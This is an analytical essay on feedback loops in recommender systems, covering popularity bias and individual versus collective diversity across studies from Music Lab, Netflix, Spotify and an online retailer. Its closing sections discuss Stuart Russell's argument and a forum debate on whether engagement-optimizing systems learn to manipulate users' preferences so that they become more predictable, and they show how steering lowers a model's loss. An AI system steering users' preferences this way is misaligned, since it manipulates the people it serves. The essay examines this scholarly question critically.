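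Krumme and colleagues fitted a variant of Pólya's urn to the data. In their model, a visitor chooses a song to hear based on its position, its download count and the appeal of its title, then downloads it with a probability that depends only on its quality. For the sorted version, the model gives an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, against 0.51 in the experiment. They conclude that popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they liked them. The direct evidence for this is thin, because part of it comes from the independent group, whose members never saw how popular the songs were. In that group, songs with appealing titles were no more likely to be downloaded once heard.

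When the model simulated more visitors, with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, a song's share still differed by 0.0083 between sorted worlds, while without download counts the difference fell to 0.00005. As in the urn, the extra data did not remove the effect of early luck in the sorted worlds. But the number of downloads per 100 listens rose from 39 to 51, so popularity also led people to songs they wanted to keep.

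Wider sampling may reduce the role of luck. In a third experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants, Salganik and Watts found similar inequality but apparently less unpredictability. These participants each listened to about twice as many songs, which made it harder for good songs to go unnoticed. In another experiment, with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

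### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same download counts, whereas a recommender can give each person a different list, which could in principle help people find less popular items that suit them. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) argue in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* that the feedback loop will still amplify popularity bias, and they support this with a simulation.

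Their formal argument starts with N logged ratings, whose items have some average popularity. It assumes that the recommended items are more popular than this by an amount θ. If users accept K recommendations, then

new average = old average + K × θ / (N + K).

For example, suppose the data contains 1,000 ratings of items with an average popularity of 100, and the recommended items have an average popularity of 150. After users accept 100 recommendations, the average in the data rises to about 104.5. The next recommendations start from this higher average, so Mansoury and colleagues conclude that they will be more popular than the last ones.

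The argument for this conclusion assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it shows how an existing bias spreads but doesn't show that a recommender must have one. It also assumes that θ doesn't shrink too quickly. If θ falls from 50 to 40 in the example, the average popularity of the next recommendations drops to 144.5. The formula doesn't determine how θ changes, so the simulation has to show this.

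The simulation uses 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trains on 80% of the data and gives every user a list. The user then picks a film from the list, with a probability that falls exponentially with rank, and the simulation adds the film and an estimated rating to the data. The recommender uses one of three algorithms. MostPopular recommends the most popular films that a user has not yet rated, and UserKNN relies on the 50 users with the most similar ratings. BPR (Bayesian personalized ranking) is a form of matrix factorization that learns from which films a user rated and ignores the scores.

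The average popularity of recommended films rose over the rounds under all three algorithms, most steeply under BPR. Catalogue coverage, the percentage of films that appear in at least one user's list, fell. The decline was especially clear under BPR, which had started with relatively high coverage. Mansoury and colleagues leave the reason for BPR's steeper trend to later work, and suggest that methods for reducing popularity bias in each round would also slow the bias's growth from round to round.

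Part of the rise in average popularity may be automatic, because if popularity means the number of ratings a film has, it increases whenever users add ratings. With one new film per user per round, the simulation adds about 120,000 ratings, or 33 per film. The average film starts with 270, so even random recommendations would raise average popularity by about 12%. The study does not include a random recommender or one trained only once, so it cannot separate this growth from amplification. The fall in coverage is better evidence of amplification, because adding ratings does not by itself make a recommender show fewer films.

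### Represented taste and the smaller group

Mansoury and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the mix of genres in each user's ratings moved from the original mix. The divergence is the sum, over all genres, of the original share times the logarithm of the original share divided by the new one. If a user's ratings go from half comedy and half drama to 60% comedy and 40% drama, the divergence is 0.02. If they reach 75% and 25%, it is 0.14. The average divergence grew under every algorithm.

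Only the system's record of people's tastes drifted, because the simulated users choose by rank and have no preferences of their own that could change. But the recommender learns from that record, so it may get worse at finding the dramas Ana would still enjoy.

The genre profiles of men and women also grew more alike. Men made up 72% of the users and had given 75% of the ratings, so the average profile was closer to theirs from the start. Over the rounds, the women's profile moved towards the population's original average, while the men's moved slightly away from it. Individual women's profiles also changed more than men's. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to recommendations that reflect the majority's choices, and conclude that the feedback loop affects minority users more.

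Women had rated fewer films than men, an average of 144 each compared with 174, which could explain some of the difference. Adding 20 films would make the new films 12% of the average woman's profile and 10% of the average man's, so the same recommendations would change the woman's profile more. Comparing men and women with equally long histories could separate the two explanations. The paper suggests grouping users by profile size in future work.

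### Newer algorithms at Netflix

In an experiment at Netflix, updates to the recommender made viewing less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the experiment, while the treatment group got the regular system, which Netflix continued to update. The updates included new model designs and training procedures, different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings, specialized rankers for parts of the interface, and revised input data. None of them was meant to favour or penalize popular titles.

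The Herfindahl index was 5.7% lower in the treatment group for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays. The inverse of this index is the number of equally popular titles that would give the same concentration. If that number were 100 in the control group, it would be about 106 in the treatment group for recommendations and about 101 for plays. The change in what people watched was therefore small, though statistically clear. Plays probably changed less than recommendations because people also search for titles and continue series they have started.

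Most of the gains went to moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues call the most-played 5% of titles "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail", and everything between them the "middle tail". Superstars lost some of their share, nearly all of it to the middle tail, and the long tail's share hardly changed. The finding conflicts with predictions that better recommendations would help hits and niche titles at the expense of titles in between. It also differs from a model by Fleder and Hosanagar in which recommenders that learn from past sales concentrate demand on popular products.

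The treatment group also spent 0.37% more hours viewing, tried 1.2% more titles and watched something on 0.21% more days. A larger share of its plays came from recommendations, which suggests that people wanted the less popular titles on the page. If the system had simply swapped hits for obscure titles, viewers could have searched for the hits or watched less.

It is unclear whether the average title suited viewers better. The treatment group watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, for shorter ones) on the first day, but they got that far in a slightly smaller share of the titles they started. The share of ratings that were thumbs up also fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues note that viewers tend to like titles less as they start more of them, so the extra plays may have lowered the average. After adjusting for this, they found the data consistent with either an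 improvement or a decline in quality.

### Better inference from the same data

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by how much a recommender can learn from limited data. In their model, a title's value to a viewer is its general popularity plus a personal component. The recommender knows the title's popularity but gets only a noisy signal of the personal component, so it gives that signal a weight between 0 and 1:

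score = popularity + w × signal, where w = αv / (1 + αv)

Here v measures how much personal tastes vary, and α is the precision of the signal, which equals the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data on the title. When the signal is imprecise, w is close to zero and the recommender falls back on popularity.

Suppose v is 1, and Ana is choosing between a hit with popularity 1 and a moderately popular drama with popularity 0. Her signal is 2 for the drama, which means she would probably like it much more than most people do, and 0 for the hit, which means her view of it is probably average. If the precision for the drama is 0.5, its weight is 1/3 and its score is 0.67, below the hit's score of 1, so the recommender shows her the hit. If better technology triples the precision to 1.5 with the same amount of data, the weight rises to 0.6 and the score to 1.2, so the recommender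 shows her the drama.

A niche title may still lose to more popular ones when the technology improves. With popularity −1 and a precision of only 0.1, a title with a signal of 3 scores −0.73, and tripling the precision raises the score only to −0.31. Hits gain little because the recommender already shows them to nearly everyone who would like them most. Moderately popular titles have enough data for better technology to help them, and enough potential viewers for the improvement to affect the totals.

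The experiment fits this account but does not distinguish it from other explanations. The main version of the model assumes that improvements help the middle tail most, which almost directly implies its prediction that recommendations will move there. In the more detailed version, improvements first help hits, then the middle tail and eventually niche titles. Aridor and colleagues argue that the precision of Netflix's signals is in the intermediate range, but they do not measure it. Changing the weights on plays and thumbs could also have shifted recommendations away from hits without any improvement in inference.

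All six authors worked at Netflix during the project. Netflix had tested each update separately to confirm that it was an improvement, so some rise in viewing was to be expected. The fall in concentration is more informative, since Netflix had not chosen the updates to reduce concentration. However, the experiment cannot show which of the four kinds of update caused the fall, because they were introduced together.

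The experiment also does not measure the effect of the feedback loop. Both groups had a recommender, so the results do not show how having recommendations compares with having none. The control group's system was frozen at one version, but the paper does not specify whether its models kept learning from new viewing data. If both groups' models learned from a shared pool of data, feedback through that pool would have affected them equally and would not appear as a difference between the groups. An updated system could be less biased towards popular titles than its predecessor and still amplify the remaining bias.

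### Comparison with older algorithms

Sixty days of updates change the technology only slightly. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate what would happen if Netflix went back to much older methods. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to 35 days of data from about two million US subscribers, covering roughly 7,000 titles. The model infers a viewer's current tastes from their viewing history and adds a bonus for titles that appear in their recommendations. The researchers then replaced the recommendations in the model and calculated what people would watch. The table gives changes relative to the current system. Engagement is the probability that a viewer plays anything on a given day.

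| Replacement | Engagement | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Matrix factorization concentrated viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same hits, although it kept more people watching. This concentration is consistent with the strong popularity bias that Mansoury and colleagues found in BPR, another factorization method. It also suggests that simulations built on older algorithms may overstate how much current systems favour hits. The Gini coefficient barely changes in any row, probably because the thousands of little-watched titles dominate it, while the Herfindahl index depends mainly on the most-watched titles.

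Zielnicki and colleagues also find that moderately popular titles gain most from targeting, the extra effect of recommending a title to the people the system picks for it. Recommending a title to an average viewer roughly triples the chance that they watch it. But this effect accounts for only 7% of the difference in the chance of watching between targeted viewers who see the recommendation and average viewers who do not. Another 42% is because targeted viewers respond more strongly to the recommendation, and 51% is because they were more likely to watch the title anyway.

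These comparisons are estimates from a model, and Netflix did not run the older systems on real viewers. The matrix factorization method was a basic, untuned version that does not reproduce any system Netflix used. The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less so. The predicted and observed shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86. But that experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, which is far less than replacing the whole system would. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

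The calculation also covers a single change of recommender, with no retraining on the viewing that would follow, so the figures in the table exclude any further amplification over repeated rounds. Viewing would be only 2.5% less concentrated under random recommendations than it is now, but this is not clear evidence that most of the concentration reflects what people want, because the model infers those wants from viewing histories that years of recommendations helped to shape.

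## Individual variety and collective variety can move in opposite directions

A better recommender made viewing at Netflix slightly less concentrated overall, but that result does not show whether individual subscribers watched a wider range of titles. A recommender can introduce each person to new items but send everyone to the same ones. It can also narrow each person's range while spreading total consumption over more items. Field experiments have found something close to each pattern. An online retailer's recommendations concentrated sales without clearly narrowing what individuals bought, whereas Spotify's personalized podcast recommendations narrowed individuals' listening and spread total listening more evenly. The comparison groups explain much of this difference, because the retailer's saw no recommendations and Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts.

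### Four users and one hit

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev each play a different song twice. Each song has a quarter of the eight plays, so the Herfindahl index is 0.25. A recommender then gets each of them to replace one play with the same fifth song. Individual diversity rises, because each user now plays two distinct songs instead of one. But the fifth song now has half of all plays and the other four have an eighth each, so the index rises to 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 0.3125, which means collective diversity has fallen.

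For the reverse case, suppose all four users start by playing the same two hits once each, which gives an index of 0.5. A personalized recommender then finds each user a different favourite, which they play twice. Each now hears one song instead of two, but the index falls to 0.25.

If N users all consume the same amount, the two kinds of diversity are related by

collective index = (1/N) × average individual index + (1 − 1/N) × average overlap.

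Here the individual index is the Herfindahl index of one user's own plays. The overlap between two users is the sum, over all songs, of the product of their play shares. When the four users discover the hit, the average individual index falls from 1 to 0.5, but the overlap rises from 0 to 0.25. The collective index is therefore 0.125 + 0.1875 = 0.3125, which matches the earlier calculation.

The individual index has a weight of a quarter with four users but only one in a million with a million users, at which point collective concentration depends almost entirely on overlap. The collective index can still never exceed the average individual index, but below that limit a platform cannot infer either index from the other.

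The choice of measure matters in this example. When the hit arrives, the entropy of all plays stays at 2 bits because the extra song offsets the greater concentration. The Gini coefficient of one user's plays stays at 0 if it covers only the songs that user has played, but falls from 0.8 to 0.6 if it covers all five songs. Researchers have used both versions to measure individual diversity.

### Two products and a self-reinforcing lead

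An early theoretical case for opposite movements comes from Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Their mathematical model has a group of similar customers who choose between two products, white and black. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability p. The system recommends whichever product the group has bought more often so far, and customers accept the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

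p × (1 − r) + r while white leads, and p × (1 − r) while it trails.

White's market share settles at one of these two values. The first is possible only if it is above one half, and the second only if it is below one half, since otherwise the leader would change.

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.5, white ends up with 85% of sales in about 73% of runs and 35% in the rest, compared with 70% without recommendations. For two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance of white's share from one half, so it rises from 0.20 to an average of about 0.30. If p is 0.55 and r is 0.75, white ends up with either 89% or 14%, depending on chance early in the run. Concentration can also fall. If p is 0.6 and r is 0.25, one of the two possible outcomes gives white 45%, which is closer to an even split than the 60% it would have without recommendations. But for most values of p and r, concentration rises on average.

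This model treats the customers as interchangeable, so it has no individual diversity to measure. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also simulated 50 consumers and 50 products, placed on a map of tastes. Consumers initially know many of the mainstream products near the centre and a few products close to their own taste. Among the products they know, they are about 1,000 times less likely to choose one that is twice as far from their taste as another. A recommendation makes them permanently aware of a product and can temporarily make them more likely to buy it.

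With simple collaborative filtering, the simulated recommender could increase individual diversity while reducing collective diversity, because people discovered new products but similar people discovered the same ones. Some shops lower the scores of products that are popular with everyone, assuming customers already know them, but Fleder and Hosanagar found that this may not be enough to increase collective diversity.

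They measured all these effects against a market without recommendations. They also point out that a recommender could increase diversity if it replaced a bestseller list, which favours popular products even more.

### Users who do not know what they will like

People can also narrow their own choices without a recommender. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. People don't know in advance how much they will enjoy a film, but each one they watch helps them predict how much they would enjoy similar ones.

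Their example has four films arranged in a circle, so each has two neighbours and one opposite. A user initially expects a value of 0 from every film, with a variance of 1, and the values of neighbouring films have a correlation of 0.5. The user watches one film and values it at 0.5. This raises the expected value of its neighbours to 0.25 but that of the opposite film to only 0.125, so the user watches a neighbour next.

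If the first film had been a disappointment, with a value of −0.5, the expected value of its neighbours would drop to −0.25 and that of the opposite film to −0.125. A user who cares only about expected value would then try the opposite film. But watching the first film also makes its neighbours more predictable, with a variance of 0.75 against about 0.94 for the opposite film. A cautious user subtracts γ/2 times the variance from the expected value, where γ measures dislike of risk, and so chooses a neighbour if γ is above 4/3. People may therefore stay with a kind of film they did not enjoy because they can better predict how much they will like it.

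In the full simulation, each user makes 20 choices from 200 items. An item's value is partly common to everyone and partly personal. The recommender combines the exact common value with the user's own beliefs. Recommendations widen each user's choices but make users more alike, because everyone learns about the same good items. With ideal recommendations, the average Jaccard index falls between the levels with and without ordinary recommendations. Users without recommendations are therefore less alike than they should be, because they miss items that many of them would have enjoyed.

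Recommendations raised the average value users got, but greater variety did not always come with greater enjoyment. Among risk-neutral users without recommendations, those with more varied consumption enjoyed it less, because disappointment led them to try other kinds of items. None of these results depends on retraining, because the recommender has the common values from the start.

Aridor and colleagues built the model to explain the findings of a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues of film choices on MovieLens. The study found that people's choices narrowed over time even when recommendations did not guide them, and that recommendations could make their choices more varied. But MovieLens users decide whether to follow recommendations, so those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't. For example, people who enjoy exploring might both follow recommendations more and narrow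 their choices less.

### A retailer with a no-recommendation group

Random assignment removes that problem. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly showed 10% of visitors a panel of products that people who viewed the current item had also viewed. Another 10% saw products that people who bought the item had also bought. The control group saw no panel.

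Both panels made purchases more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar mainly measured this over subcategories such as speakers or desktop computers, and found stronger effects for single products. A small group of shoppers leaves more products unsold, which by itself raises the Gini coefficient, so Lee and Hosanagar compared the treated groups with random samples of the control group. The purchase-based panel significantly raised the coefficient in seven of the shop's 16 departments, for example from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pet products. The view-based panel significantly raised it in four. Neither panel significantly lowered it in any department.

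Individual diversity showed no consistent change across departments. The measure could barely change, because it was a Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue and most buyers bought only one item. With 963 subcategories, a buyer scores 0.9990 for buying from one and 0.9979 for buying equally from two. For films, which Lee and Hosanagar examined more closely, individual diversity rose significantly while collective diversity fell.

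They then examined which subcategories had customers in common, linking two subcategories if at least one customer bought from both. The table compares the control group with the purchase-based panel.

| Measure | No panel | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of the top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Market share of the top five | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Average links of the top five | 36.2 | 51.8 |
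| Purchases per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |

Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more, but in the same directions. The links are weaker evidence for exploration than the market shares are for concentration, because a subcategory that attracts more buyers will usually gain links even if each buyer's range stays the same.

The less popular half of subcategories sold more per user with either panel than without one, but lost market share because the popular half gained more. The recommender could therefore increase a small producer's revenue while reducing its relative visibility.

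### Podcasts chosen by popularity or by taste

Spotify's experiment produced the opposite pattern. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic data.

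| Outcome | Change with personalization |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Individual diversity of listeners (entropy over 13 categories) | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners' category mixes | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient of streams, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 → 0.642 |

Personalization made each listener's podcasts more alike in category, made listeners more different from one another, and spread streams more evenly across podcasts.

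The fall in individual diversity applies only to people who streamed at least one podcast. If non-listeners count as having zero diversity, the average rises by 21.2%, because personalization led many more people to try a podcast. The listeners in the two groups may also be different kinds of people, so Holtz and colleagues used age, gender and account age to estimate the effect on people who would have listened with either list. They found that diversity fell for these people too.

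Category tags may account for some of the fall. A podcast can have several tags, and the researchers divided each stream evenly among them, so someone who plays a single podcast gets an entropy of 2 bits if it has four tags and zero if it has one. The number of tags matters here because the people whom personalization persuaded to listen streamed an average of only about 1.5 podcasts each. If the personalized lists contained podcasts with fewer tags, measured diversity would fall even if everyone still played one podcast. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from a real narrowing in what people played.

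Some of the change appeared outside the home page. Streams from places such as search and the user's library rose by 10.5%, and the individual diversity of those streams fell by 3.3%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have affected what people looked for on their own. A simpler explanation is that people went back to podcasts they had found in the recommended row. The row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so they had to find later episodes elsewhere in the app.

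The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, although Spotify was also showing podcasts less prominently by then. Two weeks with a fixed list is a weak test of whether recommendations change people's tastes, and it doesn't test feedback, because the lists did not respond to what users played.

Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen on a news website. Personalization narrowed what individuals read there too, including in sections that weren't personalized.

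### Songs that people choose for themselves

Music listening on Spotify also appears narrower when an algorithm picks the songs. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. It represented each song as a vector, so that songs that often appear in the same playlists lie close together. A user's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the songs they play and the mean of those vectors, so a higher score means less varied listening. The score is 1 for someone who plays only one song, and about 0.71 for someone who plays two songs with perpendicular vectors equally often. Unlike entropy, it is higher for two Beatles songs than for a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

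Anderson and colleagues computed separate diversity scores for songs users chose and for songs from personalized playlists, curated playlists and automatic radio stations. The chosen songs were typically much more diverse. Users whose listening became more varied over time also tended to move away from algorithmic listening.

These comparisons do not show that algorithms narrow a person's listening overall. A radio station based on one song is supposed to play similar songs. Suppose Ana splits her own choices equally between rock and folk, then starts spending half her listening time on a recommended jazz playlist. Although the playlist has no genre variety, it raises the genre entropy of her listening from 1 bit to 1.5 bits. The shift over time is also ambiguous, because a growing interest in music could lead people both to search more and to listen more widely.

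The effect of recommendations on the diversity of listening may depend on both the type of recommendation and the type of listener. *Follow the guides* sorts listeners on music platforms into four groups and compares algorithmic recommendations with those of human editors. The two can have opposite effects, depending strongly on the group. The study also compares users' listening histories with the programmes of popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than users did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists.

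### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Experiments lasting a few weeks cannot show what happens after many rounds of retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years using purchase records that Amazon customers volunteered for research and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. After filtering, the Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The Amazon "items" appear to be product categories, since the paper's examples include coffee and electrical outlets.

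The simulation started after six months of real data and retrained the recommender every month for 24 months. Each person consumed as many items each day as they had in reality. The adoption rate was the probability that they took an item from a list of 20 recommendations instead of choosing independently. The researchers tested eight recommenders, including ItemKNN and BPR, at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times. The table compares full adoption with no adoption at the end of the two years.

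| Outcome | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Similar or somewhat higher | Clearly higher under all eight |
| Collective diversity | Lower under most recommenders | Little changed |
| Overlap between users | More than doubled under three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15% |

SpectralCF, a method based on the network of links between users and items, changed collective diversity the most. On Amazon, it raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases increased by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%. ItemKNN directed more purchases to items of medium and low popularity.

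Much of SpectralCF's effect may have been present before the loop began. In the initial test on Amazon data, its recommendations covered 1.7% of the items, or about 25. BPR and DCN-V2, the other two recommenders that concentrated purchases most, covered 7% and 4%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. If everyone follows a recommender that suggests so few items, purchases will be concentrated even without retraining. On Last.fm, where SpectralCF's initial recommendations covered 57% of artists, it left the number of listeners per artist almost unchanged. The study did not include recommenders trained only once, so we can't tell from it how much retraining added.

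### Why individual diversity fell at every adoption rate

Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain in individual diversity at high adoption is illusory. In every simulation, the average individual Gini coefficient rose month after month. They interpret this rise as the feedback loop narrowing what each person consumes. Higher adoption lowered the coefficient's starting level but did not stop the rise.

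The paper reports this rise for all adoption rates, which would include zero. At zero, nobody follows the recommendations, so they cannot narrow anyone's choices. The paper does not discuss that case separately, and its charts of single recommenders show only rates of 0.2 and 0.8. If the rise does occur at zero, something else in the simulation must be causing at least that part of it.

One candidate is the rule for independent choices. Users choose from a set made up of 40% currently popular items, 40% items they have often consumed before, and 20% items new to them. The weight each user gives to an item's popularity is their own Gini coefficient, which measures how uneven their past consumption is. In a typical setting, leaving out random noise and a bonus for rare items, a user with a coefficient of 0.3 is about twice as likely to choose an item with 99 past purchases as one with nine.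 A user with a coefficient of 0.6 is four times as likely. Because users favour popular items more as their past consumption becomes more uneven, the rule contains a feedback loop of its own.

That cannot explain the rise at full adoption, where nobody uses the rule. Cumulative counting could contribute at every adoption rate, because the Gini coefficient covers everything a person has consumed so far. Suppose a listener plays a favourite artist three times every month and two new artists once each. After one month the counts are 3, 1 and 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.27. After 24 months the favourite has 72 plays and 48 other artists have one each, which gives 0.58. The coefficient rises even though the listener's habits have not changed and they have heard 49 artists instead of three. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month would remove this effect.

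The comparison between adoption rates is therefore better causal evidence than the trend over time, because the people and the two years are the same and only how often people follow recommendations differs. In that comparison, recommendations made individual consumption more even on Last.fm and had little effect on Amazon. But with SpectralCF on Last.fm, people mostly divided their plays more equally among artists they already listened to, rather than discovering new ones.

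### Which comparison produces which result

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Comparison | Period | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Two weeks | No consistent change | Lower |
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts | Two weeks | Lower | Higher |
| Anderson and colleagues | Users' own choices | 28 days | Lower in algorithmic listening | Not compared |
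| Aridor and colleagues (simulation) | No recommendations | 20 choices | Higher | Users more alike |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (simulation) | No adoption | Two years | Higher or similar | Lower on Amazon, similar on Last.fm |

The best explanation for why the two experiments disagree about collective diversity is that they used different baselines. A list of popular podcasts sends people with different tastes to the same few shows, so almost any personalization will reduce the overlap. Shoppers who see no recommendations search separately, and a panel based on other people's purchases leads them to some of the same products. A recommender that creates more overlap than unaided browsing but less than a bestseller list would produce both results. Netflix compared newer algorithms with older ones, and Chaney and colleagues compared theirs with ideal recommendations, so neither tested recommendations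 against no recommendations, as the retailer's experiment did.

The choice between measuring items and measuring categories does not explain the conflict over collective diversity. Holtz and colleagues suggest that it may also contribute to the difference, since they measured categories of content and earlier work measured sales of single products. But their own item-level Gini coefficient fell, and Lee and Hosanagar found more concentration in both subcategories and products.

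The findings on individual diversity are harder to reconcile, partly because their measures differ more. The retailer's measure barely changes when someone buys from two subcategories instead of one, and Spotify's depends on how many tags a podcast has. A list of popular podcasts may also give people more variety than they would choose themselves, because it doesn't reflect most of their tastes. If so, personalization could reduce variety compared with that list but increase it compared with no list.

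If people's choices narrow over time with or without a recommender, as Nguyen and colleagues found, researchers who follow only a recommender's users will see narrowing even if the recommender is slowing it down. To detect the recommender's effect, they also need to follow people without it over the same period. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show the effect of months of feedback. The retailer updated its algorithms every three days, but did so for only two weeks, and most visitors saw no recommendations.

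A longer experiment would still have trouble measuring collective effects. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the control group cannot be fully isolated from the treatment group's choices. If recommendations push a product up the bestseller list, for instance, control users will see it there and may buy it too. The difference between the groups would then understate how much the recommender had concentrated sales across the whole shop.

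## Do engagement optimizers make users more predictable?

A person whose choices narrow usually becomes easier to predict, which could give a platform a reason to narrow them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already do this by changing what people want. Theory and small simulations support part of his argument: they show that some ways of training a recommender reward it for changing its users. But no one has proven that deployed systems change their users on a large scale, and more predictable users do not always click more.

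### Russell's argument in four steps

Russell considers algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item they see. Russell thinks such an algorithm does better by changing what users like than by finding items they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The platform can then show these users items they are likely to click on, and earn more from them. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

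The argument depends on four conditions. Recommendations must be able to change preferences, and some preferences must be easier to serve than others. Training must reward the system for moving people towards the easier ones, and deployed systems must actually move people that way.

The first step is plausible, although it is hard to tell how large or lasting such changes are. In Spotify's podcast experiment, the effects of personalization shrank quickly once it ended. The second step is also plausible, but Russell offers no data showing that extremists are especially predictable. Someone who watches only chess videos may be just as predictable. Russell acknowledges in an endnote that the third step depends on the learning method. Simple supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples, may not have the effect unless the company also uses A/B tests, which compare versions of a system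 on randomly assigned users. Russell expects bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning to have it whenever they track the user's state or history.

Evidence for the fourth step is the hardest to get. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves. He also said that the algorithms have learnt to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". Such models can show what a system would do under their assumptions, but not what any particular platform does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people from gaming them.

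### A simpler explanation

In a 2021 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, several users questioned whether current recommender systems were advanced enough to make users more predictable. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences, but thought it would be hard to make people more predictable. zdgroff expected any gain from doing so to be lost in noise or outweighed by the gain from showing people what they already want.

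Noise alone would not stop a large platform. An A/B test needs about 1.4 million impressions in each group to detect a rise in the click rate from 10% to 10.1%, assuming 80% power, a 5% significance level and independent impressions. The second part of the objection is stronger, because an item that gets clicks now earns an immediate and easily measured reward, while the benefit of changing someone arrives later and is hard to trace to any one recommendation.

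Another user, reallyeli, offered a rival explanation for why platforms show extreme content. People click on it, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. The content may also make people more extreme, and they then click on more of it. In this explanation, the change in preferences is a side effect, and the system would have shown the same content even if nobody's views had changed.

The two explanations predict different choices when immediate and later clicks conflict, and reallyeli proposed a test along these lines. Suppose item A has a 10% chance of a click and no lasting effect. Item B has an 8% chance, but raises the chance of a click on each of the next 20 items from 10% to 11%. Over all 21 items, A leads to 2.10 expected clicks and B to 2.28. A system that considers only the next click picks A, while one that has learned to gain later clicks by changing people picks B.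 If the extreme item also gets more clicks now, both systems choose it, so its presence in a feed does not show which kind of system chose it.

SamClarke, another participant, questioned whether it makes sense to ask if a model radicalizes people "intentionally", since training selects whatever scores best. The distinction may make little difference to the person affected, but it matters more for the remedy. Making the system ignore long-term effects would remove the incentive to choose B, but it would not stop the system from showing extreme content that already gets the most clicks.

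### Learning and steering

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a platform that predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, making a click more likely. They show that a model can predict well either by learning people's behavior or by steering it.

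Let φ be the model in use, θ a possible replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) the behaviour people show under each. A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The loss of the new model after deployment is then

loss of θ on D(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

The first term on the right measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they behave now. The bracket measures steering, or how much easier or harder people become to predict once the new model is in use.

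For example, suppose a platform predicts the probability p that viewers will click on a video and displays the video more prominently when p is higher, so that the actual click rate is 0.2 + 0.5p. The loss is the average squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If the current model predicts 0.4, the click rate is also 0.4 and the loss is 0.24. A new model that predicts 0 has a loss of 0.40 on the existing data. Once the platform deploys it, though, the video becomes less prominent, the click rate falls to 0.2, and the loss falls to 0.20. Steering lowers the loss by 0.20, more than the 0.16 added by the poorer fit.

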